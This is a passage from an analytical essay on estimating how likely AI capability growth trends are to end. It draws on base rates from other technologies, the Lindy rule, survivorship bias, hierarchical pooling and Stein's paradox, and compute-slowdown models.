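AI Impacts chose trends in which someone suspected a jump, so it treats the frequency of jumps in its sample as a loose upper bound on how common they are in general. It is harder to guess how this selection affects a count of trends that ended. The sample probably contains more changes of every kind than a random one would, but people who suggest examples of sudden progress have little reason to suggest technologies that faded slowly.

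The estimated rate also depends on the choice of denominator. The researchers found 0.001 large, clear jumps per trend per year when they averaged across trends, but only 0.0002 when they pooled all the years of all the trends, even though the pooled figure appears to include smaller jumps. A few series with thousands of years of sparse ancient data dominate the pooled total. An estimate of how often trends end should count only the years in which a trend was running.

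Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* takes 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, so they weren't chosen for having jumps. Sempere judged by eye, mostly from the Wikipedia entries, that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. Sempere called 12 of the jumps big (24% of the sample) and guessed that about four would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. The list is broader than AI Impacts' sample, but it still includes only technologies that mattered enough for someone to write their history.

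Sempere's waiting times are an example of censoring. For 11 technologies with a big jump, the wait from 1750, or from the technology's beginning if later, ranged from 13 to 163 years and averaged 88. That gives a jump rate of about 1.1% a year, but only for technologies that eventually jumped, and nobody knows in advance which ones will. If the 38 technologies without a big jump had each been observed for 150 years, they would add 5,700 years and no jumps, and the rate would fall to about 0.16%. Sempere instead accounts for this by multiplying the yearly rate by the share of technologies that jump at all.

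The marketing researchers Sood and Tellis argued in 2005 that a technology's performance tends to rise in irregular steps rather than along a single S-curve. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012), Sood, James and colleagues built a forecasting model on this idea, using 804 technology-years of data on 25 technologies in six markets, including monitors, printers and car batteries. The model predicts the size of each step and the wait before the next one. It forecast the last five years of each series, which the researchers had held back, better than standard S-curves did. They also found that neither Moore's law nor its equivalent for hard drives held for every technology, even within a single market.

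Some of the steps come from recording only the best product on sale and counting any improvement as a step, which produces a staircase even if progress in laboratories is smooth. Anyone using such records to count how many trends have ended needs to know how long the flat periods usually last. If the chance of a new step stays constant over time, 37% of waits are longer than the average, but only 5% are longer than three times the average. A researcher who declares a trend over after one average wait will therefore often be wrong.

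For energy, Kramer and Haigh proposed a more regular pattern in 2009: new energy sources in the twentieth century grew about tenfold a decade until they supplied around 1% of the world's energy, then grew by roughly constant yearly amounts. After that switch, the percentage growth rate halves by the time the total doubles, which takes a little over four years if growth had been tenfold a decade. The exponential trend therefore ends soon after the 1% mark, while the source is still expanding. This pattern describes adoption, so it belongs in a separate class from trends in AI's abilities.

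None of these studies gives a distribution of how long technology trends last. AI Impacts and Sempere counted jumps, Sood and colleagues modelled steps, and Burg and Ausubel studied one product line. Forecasters who want a base rate for trend ends have to assemble the cases themselves, state a threshold for what counts as an end, and treat trends that are still running as censored.

### Airspeed, engine by engine

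The number of ends depends on whether a researcher tracks a single technology or the best performance of any technology. For example, three or four generations of engine raised the airspeed record from 1903 to 1976. If each engine generation reaching its limits counts as an end, those 73 years contain three or four ends, a rate of about 4% to 5.5% a year. If only the record itself is tracked, they contain one end, or 1.4% a year. Neither count should include the years since 1976, because the trend had already ended.

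The number of times a trend ends also depends on the units used to measure it. According to AI Impacts, the airspeed record rose by an average of 16 mph a year until 1956, when a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, beat it by 19 years' worth of progress. The record then rose by 129 mph a year. Measured in miles per hour, it shows steady growth, then faster growth, then a stop. But a steady 16 mph a year is 16% growth at 100 mph and only 2% at 800 mph. Because the percentage halves every time the speed doubles, the exponential trend ends several times before 1956, even though the planes keep gaining speed at the same pace.

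The count by record suits a forecaster who expects something to replace language models; otherwise, the count by engine is the better fit. In computing, new methods have repeatedly taken over in time to sustain growth. *The real cost of sequencing* describes computing's decades of exponential growth as several overlapping S-curves.

A replacement technology may be visible before it takes the record. Grace gives the example of Atlantic crossings, where ships held the speed record until 1919. The Wright brothers' first plane could already fly at about 30 mph, close to the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909, but planes could not yet fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross. They improved for years without affecting the record, and the first to cross non-stop averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. A researcher compiling a list of trend ends could record whether such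 a rival existed at the time, since a trend with a fast-improving rival seems less likely to end.

### Deriving the Lindy rule

Without a proper count, many forecasters fall back on the Lindy rule. The astrophysicist Richard Gott gave a simple argument for it. Suppose a trend will last T years in all, and a forecaster comes across it at a random moment, when it is t years old. The fraction of its life already over, t/T, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least d more years if T is at least t + d, which means that this fraction is at most t/(t + d). The probability of that is

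P(at least d more years) = t / (t + d)

Setting d equal to t gives one half, which is the even chance of lasting as long again.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, from May 2026, gives a 22% chance that AI's trend will end within two years, based on dating the trend from 2019. The essay describes this date as somewhat arbitrary and mentions 2017 as another option. Other possible starting points are 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest, and 2024, when growth in the time horizon sped up.

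| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of an end within two years | Chance of lasting another ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 17% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 41% |
| 2017 | 9 years | 18% | 47% |
| 2012 | 14 years | 12.5% | 58% |

The essay says to count from the last time the trend changed shape, and the top row follows that wording most closely. The rows give predictions about different events, because a return to the pre-2024 pace might end only the newest of these trends.

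The Lindy rule implies a hazard of 1/t for a trend that is t years old, which is 14% a year at age seven. This is higher than any of the rates from the chip and airspeed records, but those rates are averages over decades, and the Lindy hazard falls as a trend ages. Between ages 7 and 54, it averages 4.3% a year, which is within the range from those two records.

### When the Lindy rule fails

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) reports how Gott tested the argument on real cases. Gott took the 44 Broadway plays running on the day his paper appeared and predicted with 95% confidence that each would keep running for between 1/39 and 39 times as long as it had already run. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within the predicted range. For 313 world leaders, 94% of the predictions were correct, assuming none would stay in power past the age of 100.

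These tests are easier to pass than they look, partly because the range is so wide. For a trend seven years old, the same range runs from about nine weeks to 273 years. Ord also shows that, averaged over all ages, using age to estimate remaining life gives a figure that is too high half the time and too low half the time, whatever the distribution of lifespans. This holds even for people, although the estimate is far too low for children and far too high for the old, because the two errors are equally common. A forecaster who knows that AI's trend is seven years old needs a rule that works at that age, and a test across plays of all ages does not check this.

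The physicist Carlton Caves made a similar objection by offering to bet Gott that a group of elderly dogs would not live to twice their current ages. Gott's rule gives each dog an even chance, but anyone who knows how long dogs live would side with Caves. The rule applies only to someone who knows nothing about typical lifespans.

Forecasters are also probably not looking at AI's trend at a random moment. They became interested because it had already gone a long way, and few people would have asked in 2019 how long it would last.

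Ord gives another derivation that doesn't need a random moment. It carries Laplace's rule of succession over to continuous time, with every constant hazard from 0 to some maximum M equally likely at the outset. Averaging the survival curves gives

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Mt)) / (Mt)

Once Mt is large, this is close to 1/(Mt), and the chance of lasting d more years is again t/(t + d). In this model, a trend's hazard does not fall as it ages. Trends with a high hazard tend to end early, so a trend that has survived is more likely to have had a low hazard all along.

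The result changes with the assumptions. The table applies several to a trend seven years old.

| Assumption | Chance of lasting d more years | Ends within two years | Lasts another ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known hazard of 5% a year | e^(−0.05d) | 10% | 61% |
| Robustness drifts at random until it falls too low | √(t/(t + d)) | 12% | 64% |
| Constant hazard, any value equally likely | t/(t + d) | 22% | 41% |
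| The same, but at least 5% a year | e^(−0.05d) · t/(t + d) | 30% | 25% |
| Hazard rises in proportion to age, at an unknown rate | (t/(t + d))² | 40% | 17% |

The formula in the bottom row also follows if a trend's *average* remaining life equals its age, as in the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot's original version of the rule. The chance that the trend ends within two years is then 40% rather than 22%. Ord points out that the average and median remaining life can't both equal the age. The essay uses both words, but its 22% figure assumes that the median equals the age.

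If the hazard never falls below some minimum above zero, the Lindy effect fades over time, because old trends eventually face a constant risk of ending. If the hazard rises exponentially, as it does for people in later life, the effect disappears. A hard limit on AI's abilities could have a similar result. Suppose the limit is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to 28 doublings away. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, 28 doublings take about ten years, so the chance of reaching the limit within two years is about 20%. If the trend hasn't reached it after five years, the chance for the next two is about 40%, so each year of survival makes an end more likely, which is the opposite of the Lindy effect.

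A forecaster who knows only a trend's age can use the rule. Ord notes that any further data about similar lifespans should change the estimate, so even a small, carefully censored set of past trends would improve it.

### How survivorship distorts the count

Such a set would probably contain too few trends that ended. People keep long records of technologies that succeeded, but a product that improved for four years and then stalled may leave no data series. Farmer and Lafond's filter, which dropped technologies without significant improvement, also tends to exclude trends that ended.

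A database that omits many of the trends that have ended will underestimate the hazard. Suppose 100 trends start together, each with a hazard of 10% a year. After 20 years, about 86 have ended, with a combined run of 594 years, and 14 are still running, with a combined 271 years. A complete count gives 86.5 ends in 865 trend-years, which is the true 10%. If a database includes every running trend but only a third of those that ended, it contains about 29 ends in 469 trend-years, and the estimated hazard is 6.1%. If it includes only a tenth of the ended trends, the estimate is 2.6%. The estimated chance that a trend ends within two years is then 12% or 5%, respectively, when the true chance is 18%. Censoring the running trends correctly doesn't remove this error, because the missing trends are still not counted.

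Researchers can reduce the bias by choosing their cases before they know how the trends turned out. For instance, they could take every performance measure reported in a trade journal in 1970 and follow each one forward, including those the journal later stopped reporting.

People study AI's trend because it is so striking, which raises a further problem. Its age alone causes no bias if researchers compare it with other trends that had also reached seven years, but its speed does, because luck probably explains some of the measured speed of the fastest trend in any group. Suppose 20 measures of progress all have a true growth rate of 1.0 a year in logarithms, and seven years of data give each estimate a standard error of 0.35. The fastest will appear to grow at about 1.65. It will appear to end if its measured growth over the next seven years is less than half that rate, or 0.83. The chance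 of this is about 31%, even though its true growth rate hasn't changed. For a measure whose first estimate was exactly right, the chance is about 8%.

Both biases make a base rate of endings calculated from published trends too low for a trend like AI's. Luck probably explains less of the rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index than in a single benchmark chosen for its steep rise, because Epoch AI combines dozens of tests into the index.

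## Combining AI with other technologies in a hierarchical model

Even with an unbiased count of how other trends ended, a forecaster needs a rule for weighing that count against AI's own record, and a hierarchical model supplies one. Each technology has its own parameters, such as a growth rate, which follow a shared distribution that the forecaster estimates from all the technologies together. AI's estimate then moves towards the others by an amount that depends on how precise AI's data are and how much technologies differ.

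### From no pooling to partial pooling

Suppose a forecaster has measured growth rates for AI and for several dozen other technologies. With no pooling, the forecaster uses AI's data alone. METR's original doubling time of seven months, for example, gives a growth rate of 1.19 a year in natural logarithms. With full pooling, the forecaster assumes that all technologies share one true rate, so AI's estimate is the group average. That assumption is false, since beer has never improved as fast as computers. But ignoring the group discards useful information when a series is short and noisy.

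Partial pooling mixes the two. Let y be the measured rate for one technology and s its standard error. Let m be the average of the true rates across technologies and B their standard deviation. A forecaster then has two imperfect guesses at the technology's true rate: y, which is typically off by s, and m, which is typically off by B. If both kinds of error follow normal distributions, the best estimate weights each guess by the inverse of its variance:

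estimate = w · y + (1 − w) · m, where w = B² / (B² + s²)

If technologies hardly differ, B is close to zero and the formula gives full pooling. If they differ enormously, w is close to 1 and the group has almost no influence.

The forecaster also has to estimate B. The spread of the measured rates overstates B because some of that spread is measurement error. If the measured rates have a standard deviation of 0.25 and a typical standard error of 0.15, then B² is 0.0625 − 0.0225 = 0.04, and B is 0.2.

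If B = 0.2 and s = 0.05, for example, AI's own growth rate gets 94% of the weight. With a group average of 0.19, the figure from Singh and colleagues' patent study, the estimate of AI's growth rate falls only from 1.19 to 1.13, and the doubling time rises from 7 months to 7.4.

A standard error of 0.05 is probably too small for AI. In the random-walk model, seven years of data at a volatility of 0.55 give a standard error of 0.21. The improvement rates in the patent study have a standard deviation of 0.26. With these two figures, the weight on AI's own data is 61%, which is still more than half but much lower than in the first calculation.

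Forecasters can also pool some parameters and not others. Farmer and Lafond assumed that every technology follows the same kind of random process, with its own drift and volatility but a common autocorrelation. In effect, they fully pooled the autocorrelation and did not pool the drift or volatility. They had little choice, because many of their series have only 15 or 20 points, too few to test the process on one technology at a time.

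### Pooling the chance that a trend ends

AI's data are much less informative about the hazard rate, since AI's trend hasn't ended. Suppose each trend has a constant hazard λ, and hazards differ between technologies according to a Gamma distribution with shape a and rate b. Its density is proportional to

λ^(a−1) · e^(−bλ)

The average hazard is a/b. A larger a means the hazards are more alike, because their standard deviation is the average divided by √a.

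A trend with hazard λ has a probability e^(−λt) of lasting t years. If a forecaster learns that a trend has lasted that long, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by this probability and gives a density proportional to λ^(a−1) · e^(−(b+t)λ). This is another Gamma distribution, with b + t in place of b. Averaging the chance of surviving d more years over the new distribution gives

P(at least d more years) = ((b + t) / (b + t + d))^a

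Actuaries face the same problem with human lifetimes. *Bayesians learn while waiting* introduces a Gamma family of hazards for incomplete lifetime data and shows the sense in which a person, or a cohort of similar people, can learn about how long they have left by staying alive.

The table applies the formula to a seven-year-old trend. The values of a and b are illustrative, since nobody has yet estimated them from a proper set of technology trends.

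| a | b | Average hazard in the group | Lasts two more years | Lasts ten more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | undefined | 78% | 41% |
| 1 | 20 | 5% | 93% | 73% |
| 2 | 20 | 10% | 87% | 53% |
| 10 | 200 | 5% | 91% | 62% |

The top row is the Lindy rule, the special case in which the forecaster knows nothing about how long other trends last. The bottom row is close to full pooling, because with a = 10 the hazards differ so little that AI's seven years barely matter. Ord makes the equivalent point about human life tables, which summarise so many lives that one more person's survival to a given age hardly changes the estimated hazard.

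The second and fourth rows have the same average hazard, but a trend in the second row is more likely to last another ten years. Hazards vary more in that row, so a trend that has survived seven years is more likely to be one of the durable ones.

The Gamma model also gives a weight that can be compared with the one for growth rates. After t years without an end, the expected hazard is a/(b + t), which can be rewritten as

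[b / (b + t)] · (a / b) + [t / (b + t)] · 0

This is a weighted mix of the group's average hazard and AI's own observed rate, which is zero ends in t years. With b = 20 and t = 7, AI's record gets 7/27 of the weight, or 26%, compared with between 61% and 94% for the growth rate. Other technologies therefore matter most for estimating what AI's own data leave uncertain, and a forecaster short of time should collect data on when past trends ended rather than on how fast they grew.

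### What pooling does to the Lindy rule

Pooling AI with other technologies makes the forecast depend much less on when AI's trend began. Under the Lindy rule, the chance of the trend ending within two years was 50% if it began in 2024 and 12.5% if it began in 2012. Under the pooled model with a = 1 and b = 20, the same dates give 8% and 6%. The start date mattered so much under the Lindy rule only because the trend's age was the sole evidence about how long trends last.

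Pooling also removes an oddity in Laplace's rule of succession, whose forecasts depend on the unit of time. The rule gave AI's trend a 20% chance of ending within two years when the forecaster counted the past seven years in years, but it gives 22% when they are counted in months. The yearly version matches the Gamma model with a = 1 and b = 1 year, and the monthly version matches it with b = 1 month, so choosing a unit means making a small, unintended assumption about how long trends last. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) proposes a modification for events that unfold over time. A forecaster with data on other trends can instead use that data to choose b.

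Such a reason can lower the estimated chance of survival as well as raise it. The journal *Nature* had been publishing for 123 years in 1993, so the Lindy rule gave it an even chance of lasting another 123. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* argues that the prior should include known time scales. A constant hazard of one in 60 a year would cut the chance to 13%. A compromise gives 31% by letting the hazard fall with age while still taking the 60-year scale into account.

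Estimating a and b takes more data than estimating an average hazard. A single shared hazard of 3.75% a year fits the earlier example of five invented trends well. But the same five outcomes are 87% as probable under a Gamma distribution with a = 1 and b = 20, so they aren't enough to distinguish a group of identical trends from a very mixed one. A small data set may still be good enough for short forecasts, though nearly useless for long ones. For a seven-year-old trend, both models give a 93% chance of lasting two more years, but the chance of lasting 50 more years is 15% with the shared hazard and 35% with the Gamma distribution.

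### A working case with 120 technologies

The second paper in Wagenvoort's thesis, written with Joel Dyer, François Lafond and Doyne Farmer, is the fullest working example of pooling across technologies. It covers how technologies spread, and pools information about the shape of the adoption curve and the height of its ceiling.

The researchers collected 1,362 series and kept 120, from canals to mobile phones. They dropped 404 series with fewer than ten data points, 290 that had not passed 80% of their estimated ceiling, and 211 with too little early data. Most of the other exclusions were duplicates. They removed 34 series partly on subjective grounds, but got similar results when they put them back.

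Their curve resembles the logistic but bends sooner. If u is the share of the ceiling already reached, the growth rate is

g · (1 − u^(2/3))

where the logistic has u in place of u^(2/3). At 10% of the ceiling, growth has already slowed by 22%, compared with 10% for a logistic. It has halved by the time the technology reaches 35% of the ceiling rather than 50%. After the researchers rescaled each series for its own ceiling, speed and timing, this one curve explained 93% of the variation. That is a fit in hindsight, with the whole series in view.

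The model uses the same exponent, 2/3, for every technology. When each technology had its own exponent, the central forecasts were about as accurate, but the ranges around them were less reliable, because a short series contains too little information to determine the exponent.

Each technology has its own ceiling, growth rate, timing and volatility, but the prior for each of these parameters has the same form for every technology. The prior for the ceiling is very wide and peaks at 36 times the current level. The researchers chose these numbers by hand and checked them with hindcasts on the 120 technologies, rather than estimating a spread like B from the data. The approach resembles a hierarchical model, but a full one would also have fitted the shared distribution to the data.

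The hindcasts started each technology at 5% of its eventual ceiling and forecast the rest of its growth. Only 68 technologies had enough early data for this. The paper describes the typical error as within a factor of two, but its table of errors implies a factor of 2.4 to 2.8 for most of the later stages, and 2.6 to 3.4 for a logistic curve with the same priors. That accuracy is still useful for forecasts that sometimes run for decades.

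The forecast ranges were at first too narrow, especially at the top, where technologies exceeded the upper limits too often. The researchers then widened them. For a forecast made at 5% of the ceiling, this moves an upper limit from three times the median to about eight times, and a lower limit from a third of the median to about a fifth. The widening cut the largest gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies from 30 percentage points to 14. Leaving out each technology in turn when fitting the adjustment made almost no difference. The ranges needed very little widening for artificial data generated from the model, which suggests that real technologies depart from the model.

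For solar power, the method puts the present level at 0.3% to 14% of the ceiling, with a median of 2.2%. Wind is much further along, at 12% to 63%. The forecast for solar energy in 2050 has a median of about 80 petawatt-hours a year and a 90% range of 13 to 470, up from 1.9 in 2024. (The range of 18 to 290 given earlier comes from another version of the study.)

### Where solar's ceiling comes from

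Solar power has grown almost exponentially so far, so its data cannot show where growth will level off. Wagenvoort acknowledges that the finite estimate of the ceiling comes from the prior. To test how much the prior matters, Wagenvoort repeats the forecast with a sceptic's prior, which peaks at only six times the current level. The median forecast for 2050 falls from about 80 petawatt-hours to 63.

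The drop is smaller than one might expect because the data raised the sceptic's median ceiling from 18 petawatt-hours to 66. If the ceiling were only a few times today's level, solar growth should already have slowed noticeably, and it hasn't. The data therefore count against low ceilings, but they fit a high ceiling and a much higher one about equally well. AI's data are similar in this respect, so a forecaster should expect AI's record to determine the lower end of any range for AI's ceiling, and the prior to mostly determine the upper end.

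The thesis also compares three priors on the historical technologies: the standard prior, a nearly agnostic one, and one based on the technology's stage. The agnostic prior has a far wider distribution for the ceiling and doesn't use the series' own growth rate to set the timing. The stage-based prior puts the ceiling much higher, relative to the current level, for a young technology than for a mature one. Forecasts made when a technology was at 5% of its ceiling were least accurate with the agnostic prior and most accurate with the stage-based one.

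The thesis argues that an analyst can judge a technology's stage from the shape of its curve, which is reasonable once a bend is visible. But the stage-based prior treats a technology below 2% of its ceiling differently from one at 5%, and both look exponential. In the hindcasts, the researchers could tell these stages apart because they knew each technology's eventual ceiling. Nobody knows AI's ceiling, so AI forecasts probably can't benefit from the stage-based prior.

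The study is of limited use for forecasting AI because it measures adoption rather than performance, and because it includes only technologies that had nearly levelled off, so every case is a trend that ended. It excludes 290 series that had not come close enough to a ceiling, which a model of when trends end would keep as censored cases. The study is therefore good evidence of how growth slows as a technology approaches its ceiling, but it provides no evidence of how often trends of a given age continue.

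Borrowing the ceiling prior anyway, with its median of about 60 times the current level, would have large effects. If METR's time horizon doubles every 131 days, a ceiling 60 times today's horizon would halve the growth rate in about two years. AI's own data would then raise the estimated ceiling somewhat, as happened with solar. But the initial figure of 60 comes from hindcasts on technologies such as canals and telephones, and nothing connects it to the length of task that a machine can complete.

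### Baseball players and imported cars

A sceptic who rejects comparisons between AI and other technologies will object that partial pooling makes the same comparison in mathematical form. Stein's paradox, a result in statistics, seems to answer this objection, because it shows that pooling can improve estimates overall even when the things pooled are unrelated.

In 1956 Charles Stein considered someone who wants to estimate three or more quantities, each from its own noisy measurement. The obvious method is to report each measurement as it stands. Stein proved that, for independent normal measurements with the same known variance, another method always has a lower expected total squared error, whatever the true values are. In 1961 James and Stein gave an explicit version. For three measurements with error variance s², it multiplies each of them by

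1 − s² / (X₁² + X₂² + X₃²)

This shrinks all three towards zero, and shrinks them more when the noise is large compared with the measurements. With four or more quantities, one can instead shrink them towards their average, which is partial pooling with the spread estimated from the data.

*Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) applied the method to baseball. It used the batting averages of 18 players after their first 45 times at bat to predict how they would do over the rest of the season. Roberto Clemente had hit 40% of the time, against a group average of 26.5%. With only 45 attempts, the standard error for an average player is about 6.6 percentage points, so luck could explain a good part of Clemente's lead. Across the 18 players, moving every average towards the group average gave better predictions than using the averages unchanged.

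This is easy to accept for baseball players, who do the same job under the same rules. In 1977 Efron and Morris added a nineteenth quantity, the share of imported cars in Chicago, and Stein's result still holds. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, suppose that 40% of a sample of cars are foreign. The average of all 19 figures is about 27%, so the method lowers the estimate for foreign cars. If the researchers had recorded the 60% of cars that are domestic instead, the method would have lowered that figure too, and the two estimates would add up to less than 100%.

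The example supports sceptics of pooling more than its defenders. If pooling reduces total error even when it combines baseball and car data, a reduction in total error is not evidence that the members of a group resemble one another. Good average results across 53 or 120 technologies would therefore not show that AI belongs in the same group.

Stein's guarantee also applies only to the total error. Vassend and colleagues stress that shrinkage can make any single estimate worse, and that Stein's result gives no reason to pool if you care about each problem separately. They imagine two people with the same evidence about three problems, Ms. Multi-Tasker, who wants the lowest error over all three together, and Mr. One-at-a-Timer, who wants the lowest error on each. The two should give different answers. Someone forecasting only AI is in Mr. One-at-a-Timer's position, and gains nothing from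 better forecasts for sodium and aluminium if the forecast for AI gets worse.

The gain is also small when the true values are far apart, as a sceptic believes they are for AI and other technologies.

Vassend and colleagues argue that Bayesian forecasters, whose priors express what they believe, should never pool quantities that seem completely unrelated, because a shared prior amounts to a belief that the values are fairly close together. Anyone who uses a hierarchical model for AI therefore needs some belief about how AI relates to the other technologies, and can't get that belief from Stein's result.

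### Whether AI belongs in the group

The formula for the weight can hide this need. B measures how much the comparison technologies differ from one another, and they could be very alike without AI being like any of them. Suppose 53 technologies, including aluminium and sodium, all improve at close to 0.19 a year, with B = 0.05, while METR's measured rate for AI is 1.19 with a standard error of 0.21. Because the comparison technologies are so alike, the formula gives AI's own data a weight of only 5% and cuts its estimated growth rate to 0.24. Adding AI to the data used to estimate B helps only a little, because one case among 54 raises B only to about 0.14, and AI's own data still get less than a third of the weight.

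Defenders of pooling can answer that the model requires only exchangeability, not that AI works like aluminium. An extension of de Finetti's argument shows that someone who judges an unlimited series of technologies exchangeable has to treat their parameters as draws from a shared, unknown distribution, as a hierarchical model does. The sceptic then has to name a difference between AI and the other technologies that would affect the forecast, and that difference can be added to the model.

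This is a good reply to a sceptic who offers no specific difference. It is weaker against one who does, because the standard model leaves that difference out unless the forecaster adds it. The reply also works less well once AI's growth rate has been measured. With the patent study's average of 0.19 and spread of 0.26, the measured rate is three standard deviations above the model's prediction, which should happen about once in 700 cases. This is good evidence against treating AI's growth rate as a draw from that normal distribution.

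There is no comparable check for the hazard rate. A trend from a group with a = 1 and b = 20 has a 74% chance of lasting at least seven years, or 55% with a = 2. AI's seven years would be unremarkable in either case, and also in a quite different, more durable group. So AI's own data can show that AI is unusual in its growth rate, for which pooling matters little, but not in its hazard rate, for which pooling matters most.

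### Ways of letting AI differ

One remedy is to add subgroups, such as computing technologies, each with its own average. The model pulls a subgroup's average towards the average for all technologies when the subgroup has few cases. In the invented class of 40 trends, two of the 12 hardware trends ended (17%), as did eight of the other 28 (29%). If the forecaster counts the other trends as worth 20 cases of evidence about hardware, the hardware rate becomes (2 + 20 × 0.286) / (12 + 20), or 24%. The forecaster no longer has to choose between the narrow class and the broad one. But subgroups can be very small. Only ten of the 120 technologies in Wagenvoort's second paper are in information and communications.

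A forecaster can also use measured features to predict how similar two technologies should be. The group average m then becomes m + c · x, where x is a feature and c is its estimated effect, and the model pulls each technology's estimate towards the value predicted for technologies with similar features. Wagenvoort found that newer technologies spread faster, so a forecaster pooling adoption rates might use the starting date as a feature and compare a recent technology mainly with other recent ones. This pattern may be partly due to how the data were selected, because a slow technology that started recently would not have levelled off in time to be included. Predictors are also least reliable for cases at or beyond the edge of past experience, such as AI.

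Another option is to change the shape of the shared distribution. A normal distribution pulls each technology towards the group average in proportion to its distance from that average, so the most unusual case gets the largest correction. A distribution with heavier tails allows for a few extreme cases and pulls them less. The table applies several shapes to AI's rate of 1.19 (standard error 0.21), using the average and spread from the patent study.

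| How growth rates vary between technologies | AI's pooled growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 0.80 | 10.5 months |
| Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom | 1.03 | 8.1 months |
| Normal distribution for the logarithm of the rate | 1.11 | 7.5 months |
| No pooling | 1.19 | 7.0 months |

(The Student t row uses 0.26 as the distribution's scale and gives the most probable rate.)

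The normal distribution gives the least believable answer. It also fits the patent data poorly, since most technologies in them improve slowly and a few improve very fast. Taking logarithms reduces this skew. It also makes pooling doubling times consistent with pooling growth rates, because the logarithm of the doubling time is a constant minus the logarithm of the growth rate. Without logarithms, the two methods generally give inconsistent answers, much as in the example of foreign and domestic cars.

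For hazards, a forecaster can give AI an explicit probability q of being an outlier, to which the group's experience does not apply:

P(end) = (1 − q) · P(end if AI belongs to the group) + q · P(end if AI is an outlier)

Suppose the group has a = 2 and b = 20, which gives a 13% chance that AI's trend ends within two years. Suppose also that the forecaster uses the Lindy rule if AI is an outlier, and that this rule gives 22%. If q is 30%, the combined chance is 16%.

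This is the most direct way to include the sceptic's objection, and it shows two people who disagree about AI how much their disagreement matters. In this example, going from certainty that AI belongs to the group (q = 0) to certainty that it does not (q = 1) raises the chance of an end within two years from 13% to 22%, and within ten years from 47% to 59%. Halving the group's average hazard, by setting a to 1, has a similar or larger effect: it lowers the 13% to 7% and the 47% to 27%. A sceptic who thinks an outlier would hit a hard limit soon, or never, would get a wider gap, but would need a reason specific to AI for either belief.

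## Adjusting the estimate for what is known about AI, and testing it

The 16% chance that AI's trend ends within two years came from the track record of other technologies and the Lindy rule. The only fact about AI used in the estimate was the trend's age. Forecasters also know roughly how much computing power AI companies plan to buy, and that these companies now use AI in their own research. Such facts can improve the estimate if the base rate doesn't already account for them.

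### When causal knowledge should change a base rate

A causal fact should override a base rate when forecasters can measure the cause, have evidence of how strongly the trend depends on it, and can say when it will take effect. Data centres under construction meet these conditions for forecasts of a year or two. The claim that AI companies must eventually run out of money does not meet them, because it gives no date and applies to most of the technologies used to calculate the base rate.

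Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolation is often more reliable than reasoning about a task's difficulty when AI can already do the task to some degree, but less reliable when AI can't do it at all. Erdil's example is a 2016 table of AI's abilities by the researcher Andrew Ng. A forecaster who extrapolated from that table would have missed programming and mathematics, because it included neither. By this argument, extrapolation suits forecasts of the time horizon, since models already do many of METR's software tasks, but it is much less suited to forecasting the automation of all office work.

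Forecasters can easily count the same fact twice. AI's measured growth rate already includes the usual pace of algorithmic progress, so a forecaster who extends the trend and then adds more for better algorithms counts that progress twice. Similarly, some past trends presumably ended because money or materials ran out, so the base rate already includes an ordinary risk of shortage.

A forecaster can avoid this by splitting the base rate by cause. Suppose half of past trends ended because their inputs stopped growing, and half because the technology reached its limits. This split is a guess, since no study described so far has counted causes. Inputs then account for 8 points of the 16% chance that the trend ends. If AI's inputs are half as likely as usual to stop growing over the next two years, the forecaster replaces those 8 points with 4, and the total falls to 12%.

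### What could end the trends sooner

The most direct work on slower growth in computing power, or compute, is by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms A, and that algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute:

Y = F(A · C)

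dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

E is the compute spent on experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. If the time horizon and compute have both grown at constant rates, it follows that

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon, which is right at the threshold for counting a trend as over. Accounting for human researchers makes the fall slightly smaller, at about 45%.

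Whitfill and colleagues checked one consequence of the theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family use the same algorithms and differ only in compute. Time horizons rose with compute in a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales, with some levelling off at the top. They call this consistent with the theory but not decisive.

They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending plans, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. A time horizon of one month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Higher milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins.

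These dates already look too late. If the time horizon was 16 hours in May 2026 and doubles every 131 days, it will pass a working month (about 167 hours) in the summer of 2027, before the slowdown starts. The theory also assumes that the time horizon grew at a constant rate until 2025, but METR's data show a speed-up in 2024. Unless compute growth sped up to match, the ratio in the formula is not constant.

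Another compute forecast implies a much later end to the time-horizon trend. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then 2-fold, slowing to 1.25-fold by 2058. On a log scale, twofold growth is 73% of the earlier rate. Under Whitfill and colleagues' formula, the trend would end when compute growth fell to about 1.6-fold a year, around 2044.

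Shortages of electricity or finance would mostly affect AI trends by limiting compute, since companies can't use chips without power or buy them without money. A forecaster should therefore include these shortages in the compute forecast and not adjust the estimate for them again.

Training data could be a separate limit. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes a model of AI progress that assumes data improve in proportion to algorithms. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of its forecasters, Eli Lifland, guesses that modelling data separately would make the forecast dates a bit later, at least if AI-generated data prove hard to rely on. A colleague suggests that poor judgement and unreliable behaviour could limit how useful models are even as their technical skill grows.

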